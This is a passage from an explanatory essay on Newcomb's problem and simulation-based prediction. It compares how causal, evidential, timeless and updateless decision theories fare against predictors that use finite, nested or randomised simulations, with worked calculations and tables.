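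The first reader then imagined that Aaronson's solution became famous. The predictor could check whether a chooser knew and accepted the solution, then predict one box without simulating them, and the chooser would do better to take both. This is a real difficulty, because accepting the argument makes people easier to predict without a simulation, which weakens its premise that they may be simulated. But taking both boxes would be better only if the predictor used this shortcut almost every time, since a chooser whose credence in being simulated is just over 0.1% should still take one box.

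Moderate accuracy doesn't require a simulation. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson describes a simple program he wrote that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right about 70% of the time, and Aaronson couldn't beat it even though he knew how it worked. It did no better than chance against one student, who said he "just used his free will".

Neal thinks that a predictor can improve on such results by sorting people into finer categories, but only up to a point. If the categories include the strengths of individual connections in the brain, every chooser is unlike anyone the predictor has observed. General patterns then don't help, and the predictor needs to know how a brain with those connections works. Small events can also change the choice, such as a memory surfacing or a pencil breaking during a calculation. Neal concludes that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% requires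 simulating the chooser's thoughts and the room the chooser is in.

Such a simulation may be impossible, even with unlimited technology. In a world that obeyed classical physics, the predictor could measure every molecule as precisely as it liked. In quantum physics, the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown state without disturbing the original. Nobody knows whether thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, which a predictor could measure without disturbing the brain. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being much like the chooser, but that for some people this being would often choose differently.

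The difficulty disappears for an artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer, because the predictor could copy the AI exactly and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings. Neal treats this as a different problem. He isn't sure that the right choice for an AI is also right for a human, or even that two identical runs would produce two conscious beings.

Philosophers had discussed prediction by simulation long before 2005. Neal quotes David Lewis, who suggested in 1979 predicting a person's choice by putting a replica of them in a replica of their predicament. Neal finds it strange that such discussions overlook the possibility that the person deliberating is the replica.

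### Three unreliable simulations

If each simulation is imperfect, the predictor might run several and predict the majority's choice. Neal works out a case with three simulations and a chooser who deliberately randomises. The real chooser and the three simulations each take one box with the same probability p, independently of each other.

Let ε be the small probability, 1 − p, of taking both. The real chooser gains an average of $1,000ε from the open box. The closed box is empty only if at least two of the three simulations take both, which has a probability of about 3ε², so the average loss is about $3,000,000ε². The net gain is largest, at about eight cents, when ε is 1/6,000. Neal's exact calculation gives p = 0.999833 and an average payoff of $1,000,000.08. Always taking one box is therefore not the best policy available.

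The chooser can reach the same answer from inside the problem. They have a credence of 3/4 that they are one of the simulations. If they are, their choice makes a difference only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). CDT's advantage for one box is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000

dollars. This is zero at Neal's value of p, where the chooser has no reason to prefer either act and so no reason to regret randomising. It is also stable, because at a slightly higher p the advantage turns negative and at a slightly lower p it turns positive.

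The 1/1001 threshold doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a simulated choice settles the prediction by itself. If the chooser expects every other instance to take one box, the other two simulations settle the prediction whatever the chooser does. Taking one box is then worth $250 less in expectation than taking both, so CDT recommends both boxes even though q is 3/4.

Under CDT, the chooser should also take both boxes if they expect every other instance to do so. Every instance then takes both, and the expectation proves correct. This gives CDT a second stable outcome, in which the real chooser leaves with $1,000. UDT avoids this outcome by comparing whole policies instead of the effects of one instance's choice. The problem doesn't arise with a single simulation, because that simulation's choice always determines the prediction.

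### A simulated chooser who cares only about itself

The calculations so far assume that a simulated chooser wants the real one to have the money. Aaronson states this assumption in a reply to a reader. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail at this point. Decision theorists generally assume a self-interested agent, and *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a self-interested simulation would care about itself and not about someone in the outside world.

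Neal considers the case where the simulated chooser does not care at all about the real one. The simulation will end soon after either choice, so the decision matters to the chooser only if they are real. They should therefore reason as if they are real, and EDT and CDT again disagree, with EDT recommending one box and CDT recommending both.

Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, because it requires concern for oneself that doesn't extend to people who closely resemble oneself. A person changes from minute to minute, so the same attitude would seem to rule out concern for one's own future, which is what egoism is about. An egoist can reply that my future self will be a continuation of me, whereas the real chooser and the simulation are separate continuations of the person the predictor scanned. Such indifference may be unappealing, but it isn't obviously incoherent.

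One commenter on the 2026 post used an example to show a drawback of selfishness. Someone makes a copy of you, and one of you must choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other. Before the copying, you would want whichever of you chooses to give two scoops to the other. After the copying, a selfish follower of CDT will take the single scoop. The example shows why people might want to bind themselves in advance, but a selfish person can accept that and still think it rational to take the single scoop.

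In Newcomb's problem, a simulated chooser needs to care only slightly about the real chooser's winnings for one-boxing to be the better choice. If q is 1/2 and a simulated chooser values each dollar for the real chooser at a fraction c of what a dollar would be worth to them if they were real, one-boxing is better whenever c is above 0.001. Neal's 2006 paper also mentions a chooser who always intended to give the money to a good cause. That person wants the real box to be full whether or not they are the simulation, even if they have no sympathy for the real chooser.

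### A simulation that is not conscious

The 2026 post also objects that we can stipulate that the simulated procedure isn't conscious. The chooser knows that they are conscious, so they then know that they are real.

A commenter replied that if the chooser can detect this difference and it affects the decision, the simulation is a poor predictor. To be accurate, an unconscious simulation would also have to report being conscious and take both boxes for that reason. So the real chooser, who reasons the same way, would find the closed box empty.

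This shows that the reasoning costs the chooser money, but not that its conclusion is false. If the chooser is conscious and the simulation isn't, the chooser is right to set q to zero, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal accepts this, and thinks that anyone who regards the simulation as a "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no experience, should treat its prediction like one based on statistical categories.

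Cooper and colleagues suggest that it might not matter whether the predictor simulates anyone. If choosers should identify with things based only on how those things behave or function, a prediction that always matches the chooser's act may count as a copy of the chooser. The chooser should then give some credence to being "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind". This argument removes the objection from consciousness by making consciousness irrelevant, but someone who is sure they have experiences has little reason to accept it.

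### Telling the real chooser apart

The argument also fails if the chooser can find out in some other way that they are real. Suppose Omega simulates an agent that follows the same decision theory but has different goals, such as pleasant experiences for itself instead of money for the real chooser. If the real chooser knows this, they can check their own goals and rule out being the simulation. CDT then recommends taking both boxes. TDT can still recommend taking one box if the different goals don't affect how the decision procedure answers the question, because the simulation's output and the real chooser's are then still linked.

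Omega can't freely change the simulated chooser's goals, because goals affect choices and the simulation is useful only if the simulated chooser does what the real one does. A chooser who doesn't know which goals Omega gave the simulation can't conclude from their own goals that they are real.

Omega could more directly say, "You are not the simulation." If Omega also says this in the simulation, the statement is false there. A chooser who knows that the real and simulated choosers both hear it learns nothing from it, so q stays at 1/2 and CDT still recommends one box.

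If Omega says the sentence only to the real chooser, it is always true. But the simulated and real choosers then hear different messages. As in Problem 1, if they know this and want the real chooser to have the money, they can take one box in the simulation and both in the room, so Omega's prediction is wrong.

Omega therefore can't simulate the exact situation, include the sentence "You are not the simulation", and be truthful to everyone. Running more simulations, even infinitely many, wouldn't help, because the sentence is false for every simulated listener. In Problem 1, by contrast, an endless chain of simulations would make the announcement of an earlier simulation true for every listener. Omega can truthfully tell everyone "You are not the simulation" only if it predicts without simulating any listeners. In that case q is zero, CDT recommends taking both boxes, and EDT and TDT recommend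 taking one.

### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

CDT normally recommends taking both boxes, but it recommends taking only one if the chooser may be the simulation and cares about the real chooser's money. EDT and TDT recommend one box even without these assumptions. A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a theory that recommends one box here is no longer CDT, because it lets a choice affect an earlier prediction.

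Neal replied that the real and simulated choosers are two people who make two decisions, one before the prediction and one after it. CDT can handle a chooser who doesn't know which of the two they are. People often have to act without knowing whether someone else has already made a decision that they might influence. Neal is right that this requires no change to the theory, because CDT still considers only causal effects and the chooser is merely unsure which effects their act has.

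The simulation argument and timeless decision theory (TDT) both recommend taking one box, but they reason differently. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument, the chooser influences either the prediction or the real choice, never both. A TDT agent decides as if it controlled both.

Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem require the chooser to know how the set-up works, including that the predictor has already filled the boxes. A chooser who may be the simulation doesn't know that the boxes have been filled. Neal says that Newcomb's problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible if we insist on this condition, and that if we relax it, EDT and CDT agree, so the problem can't help us choose between them. Either way, he thinks the appeal of taking one box when the predictor is nearly perfect is no longer evidence for EDT.

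Many one-boxers will feel that this misses their reason for taking one box. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation. A predictor might do better than chance by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. CDT and EDT can still disagree in that case, and MacAskill thinks that functional decision theory would side with CDT, because the predictor doesn't run anything resembling the chooser's procedure.

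The simulation argument settles the disagreement for only one kind of predictor. Each policy still earns the same amount, but followers of CDT now take one box because they believe they may be the simulation. They therefore earn $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 and no longer fall behind followers of EDT and TDT.

### Adding nested levels

Suppose the simulation contains a simulated Omega that simulates the chooser again, and so on for n levels. Each simulated chooser's decision determines the contents of the box one level up, and the boxes stay shut until everyone has chosen. There are n simulated choosers and one real one. If the chooser spreads their credence evenly among these, their credence in being simulated, q, is n/(n + 1). This is 1/2 for one level and 2/3 for two, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

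The formula for the threshold depends on whose money the choosers care about. Only the simulation directly below the real chooser affects the real box. If every chooser cares only about the real chooser's money, decisions at deeper levels don't matter to them, and the advantage of taking one box is $999,000/(n + 1). If each simulated chooser cares instead about the money of the chooser whose box they fill, the original formula still applies.

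| Nested simulations | q | Advantage if only real money counts | Advantage if each cares about the chooser one level up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | $333,000 | $666,333 |
| 9 | 9/10 | $99,900 | $899,900 |
| 99 | 99/100 | $9,990 | $989,990 |

CDT recommends one box in every row, so the extra levels change only the size of the advantage, shown in the third column. It shrinks as levels are added because the chooser is less likely to be one of the two whose decisions affect real money. Multiplying this advantage by the number of choosers always gives $999,000, the difference between the two policies in the ordinary problem.

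With infinitely many levels, the chooser can't spread their credence evenly, because equal credences would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero if they were zero. The chooser could instead assign, for example, a credence of 1/2 to being real, 1/4 to being the first simulation down, 1/8 to being the second, and so on. With these credences, one-boxing has an advantage of $249,500 if only real money counts.

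Some other credences reverse the recommendation. CDT favours taking both boxes if the chooser thinks they are more than 1,000 times as likely to be real as to be the first simulation down the chain. An endless chain gives the chooser no reason to prefer one set of credences over another, whereas with a single simulation they can split their credence equally between being real and being simulated.

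## How many simulations a predictor needs when the chooser randomises

If a chooser always gives the same answer to the same input, a predictor can find out what it will do by running it once. This doesn't work for a chooser that tosses a coin, because a single run shows only how the coin landed that time. A predictor whose rule depends on the probability of each outcome may need many runs, and for some rules no finite number is enough.

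The dependence function F(p) expresses such a rule. In Newcomb's problem, it is the chance that the predictor fills the closed box when the chooser takes one box with probability p. Cooper and colleagues define dependence functions for anything that responds to the chooser's policy, including a twin who only reasons like the chooser. They ask which of these functions a predictor could follow if it saw only what simulated choosers did. They also ask whether a follower of CDT who may be one of the simulations can then justify the policy with the highest average payoff, as judged before anyone has chosen.

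### A predictor that is right three times out of four

One of their examples is a predictor that tosses a coin, simulates the chooser on tails, and fills the box with probability 1/2 on heads, so that F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. Always taking one box earns $750,000 on average, which is $499,000 more than the $251,000 from always taking both.

The chooser's credence in being simulated is 1/4 with halfing and 1/3 with thirding. The dispute comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss, and she can't remember earlier wakings. Halfers say that she would have woken at least once either way, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. Thirders count wakings, and most wakings follow the result that leads to two.

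With thirding, CDT's expected advantage for one box is a third of $1,000,000 minus two thirds of $1,000, or about $332,667. With halfing, it is $249,250. Both favour one box. There are 1.5 choosers on average, and multiplying the thirder's figure by 1.5 gives $499,000, the difference in value between the two policies. The halfer's figure has no such simple relation to the policy's value. Because thirding divides the policy's gain equally among the expected choosers, the advantage and the gain always have the same sign here.

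Halfing lacks this property, and its advice can depend on how the predictor works internally. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation, then fills the box with probability 3/4 if the simulated chooser takes one box and 1/4 if it takes both. F(p) is still 1/4 + p/2, so every policy earns the same as before. Halfers and thirders now agree that the credence in being simulated is 1/2.

If the prize is $2,500, one-boxing is better by $125 with this predictor, however the chooser assigns credences. With the predictor that tosses a coin first, thirding also favours one box, by $167, but halfing favours both boxes by $125. A halfer would therefore need to know about the predictor's coin before choosing, even though the coin doesn't change what any policy earns.

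### Three simulations in a prisoner's dilemma

Cooper and colleagues' next example involves identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or defect by testifying. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug that makes her forget the first time, and a single defection counts against Dorothea. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows:

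| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting always gains Dorothea 2, and Theodora's cooperation is always worth 3 to her. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Three simulations are enough to reproduce the formula exactly. On each waking, Theodora could simulate Dorothea three times, then with probability 5/6 do what Dorothea did in at least two of them, and otherwise do the opposite. Dorothea cooperates in at least two of the three with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which is F(p).

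If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, her average payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Always cooperating and always defecting both earn about 2.08. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which earns about 2.19. The worst is to cooperate with probability 0.36, which earns about 1.68.

From the inside, Dorothea may be herself or one of six simulations, three on each waking, so thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 in being simulated. A simulated Dorothea affects the majority only if the other two in her group disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). She then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating on that waking by 2/3, and this helps the real Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other waking. CDT's advantage for cooperating is therefore

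(6/7) × 3 × (4/3)p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

This is zero at both the best and worst policies. It is −2/7 if she expects always to cooperate or always to defect, because the other two simulations then never disagree. A policy is ratifiable if someone who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else. Dorothea has three ratifiable policies: cooperating with probability 0.88, cooperating with probability 0.36, and always defecting.

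The economists Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that when everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it, the policy that is best in advance is ratifiable for CDT with thirding. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to every problem in which the dependence comes from a fixed number of simulations. A policy is ratifiable exactly when the average payoff doesn't slope upwards as the policy shifts towards any act. The best policy always meets this condition, but so does a policy that is best only among nearby policies. The worst policy may meet it too, because the slope can be zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

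The theorem therefore shows that CDT can justify the best policy, not that a follower of CDT will adopt it. Neal's predictor with three unreliable simulations is another example, in which one-boxing with a probability of about 1/6,000 is ratifiable even though it earns an average of $999.92 and always taking both boxes earns $1,000.

### Which rules can finitely many simulations follow?

Suppose a predictor runs N independent simulations. It learns only how many of them took one box, so its rule is a list of N + 1 probabilities of filling the box, one for each count. If the chooser takes one box with probability p, averaging over the counts gives the overall probability of filling the box as a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove the converse too, so N simulations can reproduce a dependence function exactly when the probability of each response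 is a polynomial of degree at most N in the probabilities of the chooser's acts, with no negative coefficients. The predictor that is right 75% of the time meets this condition with N = 1, because 1/4 + p/2 equals (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p).

An easier test works when the chooser has only two acts. Apart from the constant rules "always fill" and "never fill", a polynomial F(p) qualifies if it stays strictly between 0 and 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The table applies this test and some later results to several rules.

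| F(p) | Independent simulations needed to follow it exactly |
|---|---|
| p | 1 |
| 1/4 + p/2 | 1 |
| 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ | 3 |
| 0.99 × 4p(1 − p) | 99 |
| √(0.1 + 0.8p) | a random number, averaging about three at most |
| 4p(1 − p) | no finite number, but a large number comes close for every p |
| 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 | no finite number, and any number is far off for some p |

The fourth rule shows that a simple formula can require many simulations. With 98 simulations, the predictor would have to fill the box with a probability above 1, which is impossible, whenever exactly half of the simulated choosers took one box. With 99, the highest probability it needs is exactly 1.

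The square root comes from a second version of the twins' problem. Dorothea now also takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The probability that Theodora cooperates on both wakings is the same, so the probability that she cooperates on each waking is its square root. Dorothea's average payoff is 2.1 + 0.8p, which increases with p, so she should always try to cooperate.

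A square root isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly. Cooper and colleagues instead approximate it by having Theodora run N simulations and apply F to the fraction that cooperate. They prove that for any continuous F, the largest error over all p shrinks to zero as N grows. The best policies of the approximate problems then approach those of the original. In this example, once N is large enough, always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy for CDT with thirding.

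Theodora doesn't need an endless series of approximations, however, if she can decide as she goes along how many simulations to run. The following program gives exactly the right probability:

```
def theodora(drugged_dorothea):
    balance = 0
    while True:
        balance += choice([-1, 1]) + choice([-1, 1])
        if drugged_dorothea() == "cooperate":
            return "cooperate"
        if balance == 0:
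            return "defect"
```

Each `choice([-1, 1])` is the toss of a fair coin, and `balance` is the number of heads minus the number of tails. After every two tosses, Theodora simulates the drugged Dorothea. She cooperates as soon as a simulation does, and she defects if the heads and tails become equal before that happens. If each simulation defects with probability y, Theodora defects with probability

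y/2 + y²/8 + y³/16 + …,

which adds up to 1 − √(1 − y). Here, 1 − y is 0.1 + 0.8p, so she cooperates with probability √(0.1 + 0.8p), as required. There is no upper limit on the number of simulations, but it is finite with probability one and averages at most 3.2.

Probability theorists call this kind of procedure a Bernoulli factory. It uses flips of a coin with unknown bias p to produce one flip of a coin with bias F(p). As defined in *Perfect simulation using atomic regeneration with application to Sequential Monte Carlo* (2014), it may use any number of flips as long as the number is finite with probability one. After n flips, the chance that it has output heads is a polynomial in p that lies below F, and the chance that it has not output tails is a polynomial that lies above F. The gap between the two is the chance that it needs more flips. Conversely, *Fast simulation of new coins from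 old* shows that suitable polynomials that converge to F from below and above yield an exact procedure.

Not every continuous rule has such a procedure. *Exact sampling for intractable probability distributions via a Bernoulli factory* (2010) gives the condition that Keane and O'Brien proved in 1994, for biases strictly between 0 and 1. F must be constant, or it must be continuous and satisfy

min{F(p), 1 − F(p)} ≥ min{p, 1 − p}ⁿ

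for some whole number n and every such p. The square root passes with n = 2. The rule 4p(1 − p) fails, because it equals 1 at p = 1/2, where the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side isn't.

Under this second rule, the predictor is certain to fill the box for someone who tosses a fair coin, and certain to leave it empty for someone who always takes both boxes. But if it runs only finitely many simulations, the coin-tosser might take both boxes in every one. The predictor then can't tell the two people apart, so it must sometimes break the rule for one of them.

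It can still come close to the exact rule. If it runs N simulations and applies the rule to the fraction that took one box, it fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N). With 100 simulations, the coin-tosser finds the box full 99% of the time. The best policy hardly changes. It takes one box with probability 0.499875 under the exact rule and 0.499874 with 100 simulations.

Thirding can fail when the number of simulations varies. Suppose Theodora first tossed the coin until heads and tails were equal, then ran one simulation for every two tosses, without stopping early. She would act exactly as before, and the number of simulations would still be finite with probability one, but its average would be infinite. Thirding divides credence in proportion to the expected number of choosers in each situation, so it would not give Dorothea well-defined credences. Cooper and colleagues rule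 this out by setting up their problems so that the average is always finite.

They also show that CDT doesn't need a complete simulation model. CDT compares acts assuming that the chooser follows a particular policy, so its advice depends only on how F responds to small changes from that policy. If F is differentiable, meaning its graph has a definite slope everywhere, Dorothea can weight her credence in being each thing that depends on her by how strongly that thing responds. In the second version of the twins' problem, one such weighting gives her a credence of 5/6 in being Theodora and 1/6 in being herself, and cooperating then has an expected advantage of 1/6. Under any weighting that meets their conditions, the ratifiable policies are again those at which the average payoff doesn't slope upwards in the direction of any act, so the best policy is among them.

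This justifies the best policy, but less strongly than simulation does. If Theodora runs simulations of Dorothea, Dorothea has an ordinary reason to wonder whether she is one of them. But if Theodora only reasons like her, it is hard to see why Dorothea should think it 83% likely that she is Theodora, other than that thinking so has good results.

### A predictor that rewards only certainty

The last rule in the table belongs to Nozick's predictor, which fills the box only if the chooser is certain to take just that one. The obvious finite version runs n simulations and fills the box if all of them take one box, so F(p) = pⁿ. Someone who takes one box with probability 0.99 passes 100 such tests with probability 0.366. The average payoffs are as follows:

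| Probability of taking one box | 1 simulation | 10 simulations | 100 simulations | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,010 | $904,392 | $366,042 | $10 |
| 0.9 | $900,100 | $348,778 | $127 | $100 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $1,477 | $500 | $500 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In each row, the payoff approaches the exact one as the number of simulations grows. But however large n is, someone whose p is below 1 but close enough to it will nearly always pass, though under the exact rule they would never get the million. The best policy in every column is to one-box with certainty. Plotted against p, the average payoff, 1,000,000pⁿ + 1,000(1 − p), is a straight line when n is 1 and curves upwards when n is larger, so it is highest at either p = 0 or p = 1, and certain one-boxing beats certain two-boxing by $999,000.

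Certain one-boxing is also ratifiable for CDT with thirding. If the chooser expects every other instance to take one box, any one of the n simulations would empty the box by taking both, and with 100 simulations the advantage of one-boxing is about $990,089. But when n is at least 2, certain two-boxing is ratifiable too, because no simulation can fill the box alone and a chooser who expects the others to take both boxes therefore has no reason to take one.

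Using the simulations more cleverly wouldn't make the rule exact. A predictor that fills the box for someone certain to take one box must stop after finitely many simulations, perhaps after m in a row have one-boxed. If someone one-boxes with probability p slightly below 1, all m simulations of them will one-box with probability pᵐ, and the predictor will then fill the box for them too. *Multiparameter Bernoulli Factories* (2022) proves more generally that any rule a Bernoulli factory can implement is continuous, because coins with nearly equal biases produce nearly the same distribution of finite sequences.

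Infinitely many simulations would be enough. If someone's probability p of taking one box is below 1, then with probability one they would take both boxes in at least one simulation, so the predictor could fill the box only if every simulation took one box. It would detect such a person after finitely many runs, but it would have to complete the whole infinite series to confirm that someone was certain to take one box.

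The predictor could avoid this by calculating the probability from the chooser's source code, but Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that this may not be feasible. The predictor can always estimate the probability by sampling, but its behaviour then varies continuously with that probability. They therefore expect continuity in many realistic cases.

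They also note that a discontinuous problem may have no best policy. Suppose a predictor fills the box exactly when p, the chooser's probability of taking one box, is above 1/2. The chooser does better the closer p is to 1/2, as long as it stays above, so the average payoff can get arbitrarily close to $1,000,500 but never reach it. If the predictor instead runs an odd number of simulations and follows the majority, there is a best policy. With 101 simulations, the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.703, which pays about $1,000,287 on average.

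Discontinuity can also prevent CDT from justifying the best policy. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The single best policy is never to drink. But an agent who expects to follow this policy also expects the wine to be safe. Drinking would then gain 1 if the agent is the real one, and would make no difference if it is in the predictor's position, because the real agent won't drink either way. CDT therefore recommends drinking.

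They prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs avoid this result. Beliefs are reasonable in this sense if the agent gives some credence to being an existing exact copy of itself, thinks its own act makes that copy's act more likely, and gives no credence to situations that can't arise under its policy. But not every discontinuous rule has this effect. In Nozick's problem, a chooser who is certain to take one box and thinks a single simulation may decide the prediction has a causal reason not to change its mind.

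A finite version of the wine problem changes the best policy slightly. If the predictor runs n simulations and poisons the wine when any of them drinks, an agent that drinks with probability p gets an average payoff of p × (101(1 − p)ⁿ − 100), which is positive for very small p. With one simulation, the agent should drink with probability 1/202, for an average payoff of about 0.0025. With 100, it should drink about once in 20,200 times. These policies are ratifiable for CDT with thirding, and they approach abstinence as n grows. Abstinence is the best policy in the original problem but isn't ratifiable there, so CDT can justify policies arbitrarily close to the best one, but not the best one itself.

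All these calculations assume that the real chooser and the simulations randomise independently. A very accurate simulation of a computer program might copy its random numbers too. Copying them makes no difference to average payoffs in Newcomb's problem, where the two boxes' contributions add up. It does matter in a game where the chooser can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box a simulated chooser didn't take. If the simulated chooser takes neither, the predictor picks a box at random.

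A chooser with independent coins can pick a box at random and gain 50 cents on average. If the random numbers are shared, the real chooser always picks the empty box, so declining is best. Cooper and colleagues show that CDT can't justify declining, because a chooser who expects to decline thinks each box holds $1.50 on average and costs $1.

### Ten boxes and a tie

In Nozick's problem, the finite versions preserve both the best policy and its payoff. This doesn't hold for Problem 2 in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, where Omega runs multiple simulations of a TDT agent and puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes the agent is least likely to take, with ties going to the lowest-numbered box.

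If Omega knows the probabilities exactly, a TDT agent's chance of winning is the smallest of its ten probabilities, which is at most 10%. The agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability, and anyone who doesn't follow TDT can then win every time by taking box 1.

Now suppose that Omega runs a single simulation and goes by what it sees. Nine boxes are tied at zero, so the money goes in box 1, unless the simulated agent took box 1, in which case it goes in box 2. If the TDT agent takes box 1 with probability a and box 2 with probability b, it wins with probability

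a(1 − a) + ba.

The other boxes never contain the money, so b should be 1 − a, and the total becomes 2a(1 − a). This is highest when a is 1/2, which gives the agent a 50% chance of winning. An outsider who knows this policy also wins 50% of the time by choosing either box 1 or box 2. The simulation raises TDT's chances from 10% to 50% and eliminates the outsider's advantage.

The TDT agent needs to know how Omega gets its information. If Omega ran a single simulation and the agent still chose among all ten boxes with equal probability, the agent would win only 10% of the time, while an outsider who took box 1 would win 90% of the time.

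With N simulations, where N is at most eight, the simulated agents take at most N different boxes, so the money is always in one of the first N + 1. A TDT agent that picks evenly among these wins with probability 1/(N + 1), which is more than 10%. Unequal probabilities sometimes do better. Against two simulations, the agent wins a third of the time by picking evenly among boxes 1, 2 and 3, but about 34% of the time by taking them with probabilities of 39%, 35% and 26%. When the simulated agents use these unequal probabilities, an outsider who takes box 1 wins about 37% of the time.

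| How Omega looks for the least likely box | TDT agent's policy | TDT agent wins | Outsider wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | all ten boxes equally | 10% | 100% |
| One simulation | boxes 1 and 2 equally | 50% | 50% |
| Two simulations | boxes 1, 2 and 3, with 39%, 35% and 26% | 34% | 37% |
| Very many simulations, only exact ties count | all ten boxes equally | 10% | about 10% |
| Very many simulations, near-ties count | all ten boxes equally | 10% | almost 100% |

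Whether very large samples restore the original result depends on how Omega treats near-ties. If the chooser is equally likely to take any of the ten boxes, small random differences will make one of them the least taken in Omega's sample. Exact ties for last place become rare as the sample grows, so the money is about equally likely to be in any box. An outsider who takes box 1 then wins only slightly more than 10% of the time. A commenter argued similarly that the problem disappears if Omega has to learn the probabilities by sampling, because it can't detect the exact balance that triggers the tie-break.

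drnickbone replied that Omega could prove that the probabilities are equal by checking where the agent's program calls for random bits. This might not be easy, drnickbone added, because the program might call for more bits depending on the first ones, producing a tree of possibilities with no upper limit on its size.

drnickbone's alternative was for Omega to treat the frequencies as equal if they don't differ significantly after, say, a billion runs. This works. The money goes in box 1 nearly every time, so outsiders win almost always. The TDT agent can exploit the tolerance by favouring box 1 by an amount too small for Omega to notice, as drnickbone suspected it might. With a billion runs, random variation in each frequency is around a thousandth of a percentage point, so the gain is tiny.

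Choosing equally is never quite the best policy against a finite sample if only exact ties count as ties. Some ties for last place occur, so the money is slightly more likely to be in box 1 than in box 10. If the agent moves a very small amount of probability from box 10 to box 1, it gains in proportion to that amount. The change also affects where Omega puts the money, but this effect is much smaller, because an agent that chooses almost equally wins almost equally often wherever the money is.

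A related proposal in the comments gives TDT a 50% chance of winning no matter how many simulations Omega runs. Each TDT agent has a fixed random bit in its source code that determines whether it always takes box 1 or box 2. If Omega simulates one such agent a billion times, it sees the same choice every time and learns no more than from one run. The real agent wins if its bit differs from the simulated agent's.

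The proposal fails if Omega creates a new agent, with a new bit, for each simulation. Omega would then see the agents take boxes 1 and 2 about equally often and put the money in box 3. The proposal also fails if Omega reveals the simulated agent's code, as drnickbone pointed out. An agent with exactly that code would know that its favourite box was empty, and could do no better than choose at random among all ten.

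## Predictors that reveal their prediction to the chooser

In the cases so far, the chooser decides without knowing the prediction. If the predictor reveals its prediction, the chooser can react in a way that may make it wrong. This problem is separate from the simulation regress, and unlimited simulations don't always solve it.

### Transparent boxes

Gary Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The chooser can see the $1,000 in the small box and can see whether the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. Omega's rule takes one simulation. It supposes that the large box is full, simulates what the chooser does on seeing this, and puts the million in the real box only if the simulated chooser takes just that box:

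```
def transparent_boxes(chooser):
    large_box = 1000000 if chooser("full") == 1 else 0
    display = "full" if large_box > 0 else "empty"
    return large_box if chooser(display) == 1 else large_box + 1000
```

The second line is the simulation, the third determines what the real chooser sees, and the fourth is the real choice. If the simulated chooser sees a million dollars in the large box and takes both boxes, the real large box stays empty, so the real chooser never sees the million.

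A commenter on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* thought the problem incoherent. Someone might take both boxes if they see the large one full but only the large one if they see it empty, so Omega seems to be wrong whether it fills the box or not. Drescher, who wrote the post, replied that this person doesn't break the rule. They take both boxes in the simulation, find the real large box empty, take only that box, and leave with nothing. Omega correctly predicted what they would do on seeing a full box.

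On the usual reading, both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes when the large one is visibly full. The choice can't affect the contents, and it gives no new evidence about them because the chooser can already see them. But followers of these theories also take both boxes in the simulation, so they find the real large box empty and leave with $1,000. TDT and UDT recommend taking only the full box, and their followers leave with $1,000,000.

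As with closed boxes, the verdicts change if the chooser may be the simulation and cares about the real chooser's money. Dawn Drescher (2022) argues in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* that CDT and EDT would then both recommend taking one box. The argument is especially strong under Gary Drescher's rule. Suppose a follower of CDT sees that the large box is full and expects to take both boxes. If that expectation is right, the real large box is empty, so the person looking at a full one must be the simulation. Taking only the large box would then put a million dollars in the real one, which gives the chooser a causal reason to change the plan.

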